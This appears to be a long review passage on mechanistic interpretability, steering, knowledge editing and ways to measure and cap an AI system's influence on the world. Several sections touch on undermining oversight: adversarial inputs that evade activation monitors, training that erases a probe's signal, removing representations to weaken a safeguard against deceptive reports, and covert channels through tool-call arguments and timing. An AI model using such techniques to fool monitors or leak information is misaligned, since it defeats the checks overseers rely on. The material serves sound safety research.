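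In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half the claims to assert more than the methods supported. That figure depends on treating verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" as causal, and Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the papers' authors may have used these verbs only by convention.

### Disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a rule for publishing. Economists who claim a causal effect normally state the assumptions that let them infer it from their data. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same:

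1. Say in the abstract whether the paper claims a cause or an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports any causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it is wrong, or a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

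For activation patching, the list might include the claims that the circuit contains every causal route, that patching does not activate dormant routes, and that the metric captures the behaviour of interest. The arithmetic probe paper would only need the word "association" in its abstract.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers to show that the rule is needed. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind the claim, and another three did so in part. The audit shows that the practice exists, but it can't establish how common it is, because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and one person did all the coding.

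In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers and again recorded no dedicated section. But they saw only each paper's title, abstract and publication details, which can't show whether the main text contains such a section, so this result provides almost no evidence. Either 19 or 26 papers used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders also agreed poorly about whether papers disclosed assumptions (Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

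Authors can also address an assumption without giving it a section. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for completeness and reported where it failed, though Lin and Liu fault them for not stating the assumption that the circuit includes every causal route.

However, the proposal doesn't depend on the audits. A reader who saw only the high scores of the false carry alignments would have had no reason to doubt them. The reader would have known what to check if they had also seen the assumption that an alignment map does not create links missing from the network. Writing down this assumption takes little effort, but doesn't replace testing it. Lin and Liu recognise that disclosure could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for substantive assumptions and tests.

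### The case for usefulness

In 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued that researchers should be more pragmatic, choosing test tasks where success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal and judging methods by their results on those tasks. This responds to the problem that a sparse autoencoder can score well on internal measures, such as how accurately it reconstructs activations or how readable its features seem, without having found anything the network uses.

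The pragmatic position is strong where results are easy to measure. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and the evidence that it worked justified prescribing it. In the arithmetic case, sending the 100 flagged questions to a calculator cuts the errors from 100 to 10, whatever the direction does inside the network. Requiring proof of a unique mechanism first could delay useful work indefinitely, especially since unrestricted alignment maps can match almost any network to any algorithm that solves its task.

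Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. They cite cases where probes on sparse-autoencoder features failed when the inputs changed. A pragmatist can answer that researchers should test on the inputs the method will face in use. This works for arithmetic questions, but not for failures that are too rare to sample or that nobody has thought of.

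Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a failure that ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed. When someone stuck a label saying "phone" on an apple, the image model CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and written text, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar ones easy to predict.

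Causal accuracy is also not the only thing that makes an explanation good. A complete list of a network's weights predicts the result of every intervention but gives a reader no understanding. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore propose several explanatory virtues, including simplicity, accounting for many phenomena with the same parts, success on new data, and usefulness in practical tasks. They call an explanation $E$ hard to vary if no small edit would increase

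$$\log \text{Acc}(E) - k(E)$$

where $\text{Acc}(E)$ is the probability that $E$ gives to the observed data and $k(E)$ is its complexity. Suppose one explanation gives each of 100 observed outputs a probability of 0.90 and a longer one gives each a probability of 0.95. The longer one gains $100 \log_2(0.95/0.90) \approx 7.8$ bits, so its extra detail is worthwhile only if it takes less than 7.8 bits to state. With 10,000 outputs, the allowance would be 780 bits.

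Such criteria can help when two explanations fit similar evidence, but they cannot replace interventions. A carry worth 3 is about as simple as a carry worth 10, so simplicity does not help choose between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the virtues only to rank explanations that already meet their four conditions, so the arithmetic probe would not be ranked, however simple and accurate it was.

### What taking a system apart can miss

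Another objection is that causal parts may be the wrong place to look for what matters to safety. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a version of it in 2025, calling mechanistic interpretability reductionist. The behaviour of a market or a flock of birds can be hard to understand by studying its members one at a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that their model-level definition has this limit. The whole system that acts in the world may include tools, repeated calls to the network or several interacting agents, and explaining one network may reveal little about what they do together.

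Even within one network, the same behaviour can arise from different activations. In 2024, Luke Bailey and colleagues optimised inputs that made a language model produce harmful text while its activations looked harmless to monitors. The attacks produced harmful text over 90% of the time, and the monitors caught almost none of it. In another experiment, the researchers retrained the monitor after each attack, but new attacks still evaded it more than 70 times. An accurate account of the activations behind harmful answers to ordinary prompts would not have revealed the other activations that can accompany harmful text.

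Williams and colleagues argue that mechanistic explanation is not reductionist, because mechanisms exist at many levels and the lowest is no more real than the others. They also want researchers to study behaviour more closely, including unusual cases and patterns of breakdown, since these can suggest which mechanism is responsible. This defends mechanistic explanation well in principle. But most of the experiments covered so far concern a few components performing one short task, and it is unclear how such results would combine into an account of a whole system.

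Kästner and Crook recommend coordinated discovery strategies from biology, in which researchers break a behaviour into smaller functions, locate those functions and then put the system back together. They contrast this with a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which researchers choose a separate method for each situation. One such method, LIME, fits a simple linear model to show which parts of an input mattered to a particular decision. The results of such methods answer narrow questions and often remain unconnected.

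Their main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on how the image classifier InceptionV1 detects curves. The researchers

1. generated images that strongly activated each neuron in the first five layers, and grouped the neurons by what they responded to;
2. followed the connections backwards from the curve neurons, and found that simple edge detectors feed into lines, which feed into curves;
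3. checked the neurons' responses to natural images, then used artificial curves with different fills and colours to rule out the possibility that they detected only particular curved objects;
4. set the weights of a new network by hand to carry out the same steps, and found that it responded to images in much the same way.

The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences describe how it works. Rebuilding it is a demanding test of that description, because a description that left out something essential would probably not have produced a working detector. Still, similar responses alone do not prove that two networks work the same way, and detecting curves is much simpler than most behaviours that raise safety concerns. Kästner and Crook accept that this kind of research is expensive and may be worthwhile only when the stakes are high. They see it as a complement to narrower methods.

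In this approach, the arithmetic probe would be a lead to follow up. The flagged questions all contain very long numbers, so the researchers know where to look for the cause of the errors.

### What the probe can and cannot do

Whether the probe's lack of a causal role matters depends on the purpose:

| Purpose | Does the probe serve it? |
|---|---|
| Catching errors on similar questions | Yes, it catches 90 out of 100 |
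| Guaranteeing a detection rate on similar questions | Yes, with a statistical certificate |
| Suggesting what causes the errors | Partly, since it points to long numbers |
| Explaining how long numbers lead to errors | No |
| Preventing errors by changing the direction | No, 100 errors remain |
| Catching errors that have other causes | No |

The probe can also stop working when the model changes. Suppose engineers improve the model so that it gets only 5 of the 100 long-number questions wrong. The probe would still flag all 100, and 95 of the warnings would be false. Someone who knew why the probe had worked could predict this failure, which its past accuracy would not reveal. A causal explanation of why the probe flags a question is therefore useful even to someone who only wants accurate warnings.

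Using the probe in training would be worse. If developers penalised the model whenever the probe flagged an answer, training could erase the direction without changing any answers, because later layers don't use it. The model would then still make 100 errors, but the probe would catch none of them. A direction the model relies on would be harder to erase without changing its answers, although attacks by Bailey and colleagues suggest that the model might still produce the same behaviour through other activations.

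## Does a causal explanation make behaviour controllable?

A direction that later layers use is a better candidate for changing behaviour than the arithmetic probe's direction, but it may still give poor control. Three claims are easy to confuse:

1. A component affects the behaviour, meaning that some change to it changes the behaviour on some inputs.
2. Changing the component reliably produces the intended behaviour on the inputs that matter.
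3. Changing it does so and leaves the model's other behaviour alone.

The first claim does not imply the second. GPT-2's name-mover heads write the correct name into the output, but removing them barely weakened the model's preference for that name, because other heads compensated. The second claim does not imply the third either. Adding a large number to the logit for "yes" would reliably make a model agree with any statement, but the model would also answer "yes" to a request for a recipe.

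### Steering with a difference of averages

Steering means altering a model's activations while it runs in order to change its behaviour. The simplest method uses two sets of example texts, one that shows the wanted behaviour and one that doesn't. If $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the activations on the two sets, the steering vector $w$ is the difference between their averages, and the researcher adds a multiple of it to each new activation $h$:

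$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h, \qquad \tilde{h} = h + \alpha w$$

Suppose a model writes formally when the first coordinate of an activation is positive, and the second coordinate is the number of extra paragraphs the model writes. Two formal examples have activations (1, 1) and (3, 1), and two informal ones have (−1, 0) and (−7, 0). The averages are (2, 1) and (−4, 0), so their difference is $w$ = (6, 1).

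| Reply before steering | With $\alpha = 1$ | With $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0): slightly informal | (5, 1): formal, one extra paragraph | (11, 2): formal, two extra paragraphs |
| (−7, 0): very informal | (−1, 1): still informal, one extra paragraph | (5, 2): formal, two extra paragraphs |

With $\alpha = 1$, the vector affects formality but doesn't control it reliably. With $\alpha = 2$, it works on both replies, but it makes them longer than any of the examples and pushes the first coordinate far outside its usual range. The length changes only because the formal examples happened to be longer. Examples matched for length would have given the vector (6, 0), which wouldn't change the length.

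### Steering compared with prompting

The obvious alternative to steering is to ask the model for the behaviour. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two, along with several kinds of fine-tuning (further training on examples), using 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each method had to make the language model Gemma-2, in versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters, include the concept in its replies to unrelated instructions. The researchers chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and scored the replies to the other half.

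Another language model rated each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the score 0, while ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5. The table also shows how well each method detects a concept in a text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
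|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, which learns a small change to the activations | 0.741 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Linear probes are among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. Difference of averages detects concepts equally well and steers somewhat better, but still far worse than prompting.

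LoReFT also works by changing activations, so the weak results don't rule out controlling a model this way. LoReFT and ReFT-r1 learn from the text the model should produce, whereas the difference of averages is computed from activations alone. But training on outputs isn't enough, since a plain vector trained this way scored only 0.026.

With every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following instructions. At earlier layers, it also eventually made the concept less prominent. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while difference of averages scored 0.24 on both. Both models are small by current standards. The ratings cover only ordinary instructions, so they don't show which method would better resist a user who tries to undo the change.

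The low score for sparse autoencoders is less settled. The concepts came from automatically generated descriptions of the autoencoders' features, and Wu and colleagues accept that poor descriptions partly explain the result. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, based on experiments with Stack Exchange forums and two layers of the larger Gemma-2 model.

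### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Steering lasts only as long as someone keeps altering the activations, whereas editing has a permanent effect because it changes the weights. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that locating where a model stores a fact barely helped with editing the weights to change that fact.

They located facts by causal tracing, a form of denoising. In one example, the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the completion of "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the clean activations of a few neighbouring MLP layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that this recovers.

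The experiments mainly used ROME, an editing method that changes one MLP weight matrix so that the model completes a prompt with a new, deliberately false answer. They covered 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of edit layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

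Part of the reason is that edit success varied little. At every tested layer except the last, edits achieved on average more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. This uniformity limits what we can conclude from the correlation about tracing as a method, but it supports the practical conclusion that an edit can succeed almost regardless of where tracing locates the fact.

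Hase and colleagues also tried an editing task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to restore the right answer despite the noise. On this task, tracing did predict editing success to some extent, but the choice of layer predicted it much better.

An edit can change a model's answer at a layer that tracing does not identify. Suppose an early layer adds 5 to the logit for "France" whenever the text mentions Paris, and no other layer affects the answer. Tracing will identify the early layer. But a later layer can also read "Paris" from the residual stream, and an edit that makes it add 8 to the logit for "Italy" will change the answer. The early layer still adds 5 to the logit for "France", so the edit overrides the old fact without removing it. Tracing does not identify the later layer because it measures what a layer contributes now, not what an edit could make it contribute.

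For the same reason, a successful edit is weak evidence about where a model stores information. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this by trying to make Alpaca answer more truthfully on questions that people often get wrong. They used probes to pick 16 of its 1,024 attention heads. Adding steering vectors at these heads made the answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect, which looks like good evidence that the chosen heads are special.

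They then replaced the steering vectors with the best edit they could train at each set of heads. If $o$ is the combined output of all the heads in a layer and $S$ is the chosen set, the edit adds

$$\langle a, o \rangle \sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

to the residual stream. Here $b_h$ is the learned change to head $h$, $W_h$ is the matrix that carries that head's output into the stream, and $a$ is a learned vector that sets the strength. With this edit, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both nearly matched training without any restriction on heads. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were enough by themselves, and none of the five had scored well on the probe.

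However, the strength $\langle a, o \rangle$ depends on every head in the layer, including those outside $S$. An edit at a random head can therefore rely on information about truthfulness from other heads. The experiment shows that edits work at many heads, but not that those heads all hold the same information.

### What later work found about localisation

The link between tracing and editing varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tested two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with the largest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because editing kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had fallen. These correlations compare layers after averaging over facts, whereas Hase and colleagues compared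 individual facts, so even the LLaDA result does not contradict theirs.

Removing information is a different task from overriding it. In the Paris example, the edit would not remove the information, because the early layer still produces "France", which would determine the output again if someone undid the later change. *LACUNA* (2026) cites several studies in which supposedly unlearned information could be recovered. It also cites evidence that targeting the parameters identified by localisation methods did not improve unlearning.

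That evidence could mean either that the location of the information doesn't matter or that the localisation methods found the wrong place. Nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact, and comparing localisation methods shows only whether they agree. *LACUNA* avoids the problem by choosing which parameters will store the information before training the model on it.

Some recent results are more favourable to localisation. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) used causal tracing and two other tests, one of which transplants weights between models, to choose MLP layers in models that process both images and text. When using only data about the people to be forgotten, restricting the changes to these layers was important for making a model forget them without much other damage. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating certain attention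 heads removes specific capabilities. It makes sense that localisation should help more when the goal is removal, since it looks for components whose removal matters.

### Steering along a curve

Adding a vector moves an activation in a straight line, but natural activations may lie on a curve. Suppose a model represents the months on a circle, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0). Moving halfway from January to July in a straight line leads to (0, 0), which is equally far from all twelve months, while moving halfway along the circle leads to April.

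Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, found roughly this arrangement in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations for each correct answer. For weekdays and months, the averages formed a loop. For letters and ages, they formed an open curve. The researchers fitted a smooth curve $s$ through the averages, which turns a position $u$ along the curve into an activation. They then compared two ways of moving from $h_0 = s(u_0)$ to $h_1 = s(u_1)$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1:

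$$\text{straight: } (1-t)h_0 + t h_1 \qquad\qquad \text{curved: } s\big((1-t)u_0 + t u_1\big)$$

On the curved path, the model's answer moved steadily through the days in between. On the straight path, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle an unrelated word sometimes became more likely than any day.

To measure how unnatural the outputs were, the researchers also fitted a curve through the model's ordinary output distributions. The distance between an output distribution $p$ and a point $q$ on that curve is

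$$-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$$

which is zero when the two are identical. The table shows the total distance from the curve over each path.

| Task | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The curved path's total was lower by a factor of about 2.8 on average. The researchers also searched for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order. The resulting paths lay closer to the activation curve than the straight line did, though the fit for ages was modest ($R^2$ of 0.47, against 0.24 for the straight line).

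In a further experiment on side effects, the prompt was a long list of words produced by a random walk on a 5 × 5 grid, and the model's activations formed a surface that matched the grid. Moving along one axis of this surface changed the predicted word's row but hardly affected its column, and moving along the other axis did the reverse. Another experiment used a different kind of model, a small network that predicted video frames of a car climbing a hill. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly, whereas steering along the straight path blurred it and then made it jump.

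Both paths start and end at the same activations, so the curve is only more useful for intermediate settings, such as making a reply slightly more formal. Someone who only wants to change "Tuesday" to "Friday" could go straight to the end point. Fitting the curve also required knowing the order of the days or ages in advance, and Wurgaft and colleagues have not tested abstract traits such as flattery, or outputs longer than one token. Staying near natural activations doesn't rule out hidden pathways either, as Liu and Chen's experiments showed.

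### Swapping unspoken concepts in Claude

Most of these experiments used small open models. In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced a set of interventions on its production models, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes in full. The researchers looked for directions linked to words that a model could say, whether or not it is about to say them. For each layer $\ell$, they computed how a small change to an activation $h_\ell$ affects the final layer's activations at the same and later positions, then averaged over a thousand prompts:

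$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the matrix that converts final activations into logits gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. To swap two concepts, the researchers measure an activation's coordinates along their directions and exchange them. If the coordinates for "spider" and "ant" are 3 and 0.5, they become 0.5 and 3, and the rest of the activation stays the same.

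Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, it answered "6", though neither animal is named in the prompt or the answer. On 50 such prompts with random replacements of the same type, the swap gave the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

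Swapping an unspoken concept, such as "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer itself, such as "8". This suggests that the model uses the concept to work out the answer, rather than the "spider" direction simply containing a trace of "8".

A single swap can also change the answers to several questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But in a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when their strength was doubled. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Swaps failed more often when the original concept had been only weakly present, so a researcher can partly predict when a swap will fail.

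The most informative failures came from tasks that need the same information but don't use this representation of it. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question:

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
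| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the model's answers followed the swap almost every time on the first two kinds of task and were largely unaffected on the last two. Yet "Spanish" showed up in the activations at similar rates in all four. Someone who tested only the first two kinds might have concluded that they had found the model's variable for the passage's language, and would not have expected the model to keep writing Spanish after the swap.

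### Side effects and a training method

Removing many of these directions at once can have uneven side effects. At each position, the researchers removed the ten most active word directions across a range of layers, except those for words the model was likely to output next. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions like the one about spiders fell to nearly zero. Sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions were almost unaffected, but translation, summarising and writing sonnets fell well below the level of the smaller Haiku model. Testing only multiple-choice questions would therefore have missed most of the damage.

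A milder version of the removal left Sonnet 4.5 fluent but made its descriptions of experience detached and mechanical, whether they were about itself or about a person opening a letter. Random changes of the same size had little effect on these descriptions.

The researchers also used their causal account to design a training method. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, training it on what it would say if interrupted should change how it behaves when nobody interrupts. They took partly completed tasks, added a question asking Haiku 4.5 to reflect, and trained it only on reflections that applied ethical principles to the situation. They then tested it without asking it to reflect.

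In one test, the model had to write a progress report after an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. Reports were scored from 0 (openly admitting this) to 1 (presenting the bug as real). The original model averaged 0.25 and the modified model 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the modified model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's at 0.25. This is good evidence that the improvement depended on the representations the account predicted. It also shows that someone could use the same knowledge to weaken a safeguard.

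The second test gave the model a professional role with hidden instructions to mislead the user. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing a similar set of 63 directions raised it to 0.23. Here the removal also raised the original model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the increase was probably not specific to what the training had added.

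## How can a system's influence on the world be measured and capped?

The interventions in the previous sections change what happens inside a network. Developers can also restrict a network's outputs, which limits its effect on the world even if they can't explain how it works. Ideally, such a limit would hold whatever equations govern people and institutions. Some limits do, but limiting influence doesn't always limit harm.

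### Three measures of influence

Suppose a system can give one of eight fixed answers and do nothing else. One way to measure its influence is to treat the answers as signals sent to the world, and to ask how much a later state of the world reveals about which answer the system gave. If $A$ is the system's action and $S$ the later state, the channel capacity from actions to states is

$$C = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S), \qquad I(A; S) = H(A) - H(A \mid S)$$

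The mutual information between a system's action $A$ and a later state $S$ is $I(A;S) = H(A) - H(A \mid S)$. Here $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the action in bits, and $H(A \mid S)$ is the uncertainty that remains once someone has seen the later state. The maximum of $I(A;S)$ over all the ways the system could choose its actions is a capacity that researchers call empowerment.

The uncertainty about a choice among eight answers is at most $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, so the system's empowerment is at most 3 bits. It reaches 3 bits only if every answer leads to a different state. If users do one thing after any of the first four answers and another after any of the other four, the empowerment is 1 bit.

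Mutual information can mislead when an agent observes the world as it acts. Suppose the weather is wet or dry at random each day, and a system always announces the previous day's weather. Over ten days, the announcements and the weather share 9 bits of information, though the announcements have no effect on the weather. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, therefore define empowerment using directed information:

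$$I(A \to S) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_{1:t};\, S_t \mid S_{0:t-1})$$

Each term measures how much the actions up to time $t$ reveal about the state at time $t$ beyond what the earlier states revealed. For the weather announcements, every term is zero. Empowerment is the highest directed information the agent could achieve by any way of acting. With $|A|$ possible actions per step, it never exceeds $T \log_2 |A|$. Ten rounds with eight possible answers each give at most 30 bits, enough to distinguish about a billion histories. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the measure for a person whom an AI system assists, but the same formula applies to the system.

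The third measure asks how far a system can move the people it serves. *Performative Power* (2022) defines it for a firm with a set $\mathcal{F}$ of possible actions and a population $\mathcal{U}$:

$$\text{performative power} = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{U}|} \sum_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \mathbb{E}\left[\text{dist}(z(u), z_f(u))\right]$$

Here $z(u)$ describes person $u$ under the firm's current conduct, $z_f(u)$ describes the same person if the firm takes action $f$, and the investigator chooses the distance. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of a company whose published traffic predictions affect which roads people take. Suppose the distance is 1 if a driver changes route and 0 otherwise. If a false report of a jam would divert 300 of 1,000 drivers, and no other action would divert more, the company's performative power is 0.3.

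MacDermott, Fox and colleagues list channel capacity and performative power as possible measures of an agent's influence. They note that a language model's influence depends heavily on whether it interacts only with its developers or with millions of users. Performative power reflects this difference if $\mathcal{U}$ includes everyone who might use the model.

Performative power is easier to show than to rule out. It is defined as the largest effect over all actions, so an experiment with any one action gives a lower bound. A safety claim needs an upper bound, which requires knowing the effect of every action, including untried ones. The measure also averages over people, so an action that ruins one person's life but doesn't affect a million others barely changes it.

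### A cap from a fixed menu

Channel capacity has the advantage that developers can cap it without studying the world. Let $X$ be something stored or computed inside the system, $M$ the answer it gives and $W$ the later state of the world. If $X$ and $W$ are linked only through $M$, the data-processing inequality guarantees that

$$I(X; W) \le I(X; M) \le \log_2(\text{number of possible answers})$$

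Users may discuss the answer, act on it or feed it into other software, but none of this can add information about $X$. For example, if a system holds a random 20-digit account number and can give only one of eight possible answers, someone who sees its answer has at most an 8 in $10^{20}$ chance of guessing the number.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies the inequality to agents that use software tools. A filter between the language model and the tools passes only the kinds of call that developers have declared in advance, and replaces any other call with a refusal. If $D$ is the set of declared kinds, each call has $|D| + 1$ possible results and so transmits at most $\log_2(|D|+1)$ bits. With ten declared kinds, the limit is about 3.5 bits per call, and a sequence of eight calls has about 214 million possible forms, few enough for a program to check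 them all.

The bound holds only if the choice of menu item is the only information that gets out. Metere's tool calls also carry arguments, such as a file path or a server address. A permitted call that sends an email could carry 100 characters of free text, which is about 475 bits if the text uses only letters and spaces. The menu therefore has to fix the arguments as well as the kind of call. It also has to cover timing. If the system gives one of eight answers and an observer can distinguish 16 delays before it, there are 128 possible outputs, which can carry up to 7 bits.

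### Why a cap on information is not a cap on harm

*To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* describes a doctor asking a system which of two drugs to give a patient. The answer takes one bit. If one drug cures the patient and the other is fatal, a cap of one bit still lets the system name the fatal drug every time, while a cap of zero makes the system useless.

The cap fails because mutual information measures how many outcomes a choice can produce, regardless of which ones they are. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a version of this for a person using an interface. If someone rewires the interface so that every choice produces an outcome the person doesn't want, the mutual information between the person's goals and the outcomes stays the same. An interface can also offer unlimited capacity over details that matter to nobody.

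Output menus are therefore useful against harms that need many bits, such as leaking a long secret or sending a harmful program. For harms that need only a few bits, the cap has to depend on what the outputs are. Developers can penalize the system's measured impact, bound the probability of harm directly, or limit how far the system's outputs can depart from those of a model they already trust.

### Quantilizers

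In the drug example, suppose a trusted model names the fatal drug once in 10,000 cases. If the new system can be at most ten times as likely as the trusted model to give any given answer, it will name the fatal drug at most once in 1,000 cases. This limit works even if nobody knows which drug is fatal.

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method called quantilization that sets such a limit. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a trusted distribution. If $D(a)$ is the trusted probability of action $a$, the quantilizer's probability is

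$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction} \\ 0 & \text{if it is below} \end{cases}$$

An action on the borderline gets whatever probability is left. No action becomes more than $1/q$ times likelier than under the trusted distribution.

The same limit applies to anything the actions might cause. If action $a$ leads to event $E$ with probability $P(E \mid a)$, then

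$$Q(E) = \sum_a Q(a) P(E \mid a) \le \frac{1}{q} \sum_a D(a) P(E \mid a) = \frac{D(E)}{q}$$

The proof doesn't use the values of $P(E \mid a)$, so the limit holds whatever those values are. The proof assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whichever system took it.

Suppose a trading system has four options, and the trusted distribution describes how often a careful human trader would choose each. One option, crashing the market, has the highest estimated profit because the designers forgot to count the damage.

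| Action | Trusted probability | Estimated profit | Quantilizer, $q = 0.01$ | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 50% | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Diversify | 40% | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Buy after careful research | 9.9999% | 5 | 99.99% | 0% |
| Crash the market and profit from it | 0.0001% | 1,000 | 0.01% | 100% |

The quantilizer almost always picks the good trade. It crashes the market once in 10,000 times, which is 100 times as often as the human trader would. Drawing 100 actions from the trusted distribution and taking the best one also makes any action at most 100 times as likely as it was under that distribution, because an action can be chosen only if it is among the 100 draws.

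Taylor also proved that a quantilizer's expected unforeseen harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution, and that no other strategy with the same guarantee gets a higher estimated profit. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that this guarantee depends on the designers mainly overlooking harms rather than benefits. If the trusted demonstrations also include actions with large benefits that the score ignores, those benefits can cancel out equally large harms in the demonstrations' average. A quantilizer may then drop the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones, with no guarantee limiting the harm.

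Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with a flawed score. On all three, they did better by the true score than agents trained to maximise the flawed one. But only one quantilizer, with $q = 0.01$ on a hopping robot, did much better than imitating the demonstrations. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on a pinball game, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee.

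### KL budgets

A quantilizer limits how much likelier each event can become, whereas a KL budget limits an average. If $\pi$ is the new system and $\beta$ the trusted model, a budget of $K$ requires

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)} \le K$$

*To Limit Impact, Limit KL-Divergence* proposes running a powerful model alongside a trusted one and mixing their probabilities for each token so that the result stays within the KL budget. The data-processing inequality also holds for KL divergence, so if the same world responds to both models, the divergence between the resulting futures can't exceed the divergence between the models' outputs.

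How likely can a one-in-a-million event become under a budget of 1 nat? The cheapest way to raise an event's probability from $\varepsilon$ to $p$ is to scale up everything that produces the event by one factor and scale down everything else by another. This costs

$$p \ln \frac{p}{\varepsilon} + (1-p) \ln \frac{1-p}{1-\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.000001$ and $p = 0.095$, the first term is $0.095 \times \ln 95{,}000 \approx 1.09$ and the second is $0.905 \times \ln 0.905 \approx -0.09$. They add up to 1.00, so the budget allows a probability of about 9.5%. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ caps the same probability at one in 10,000.

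| Probability under the trusted model | Quantilizer, $q = 0.01$ | KL budget of 1 nat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 22% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 4.3% |

The KL budget is weak against rare catastrophes because it depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Making an event a million times rarer under the trusted model only about halves the probability that the budget permits. A commenter on the post made this objection, using the example of a safe model with a one-in-a-trillion chance of stabbing someone.

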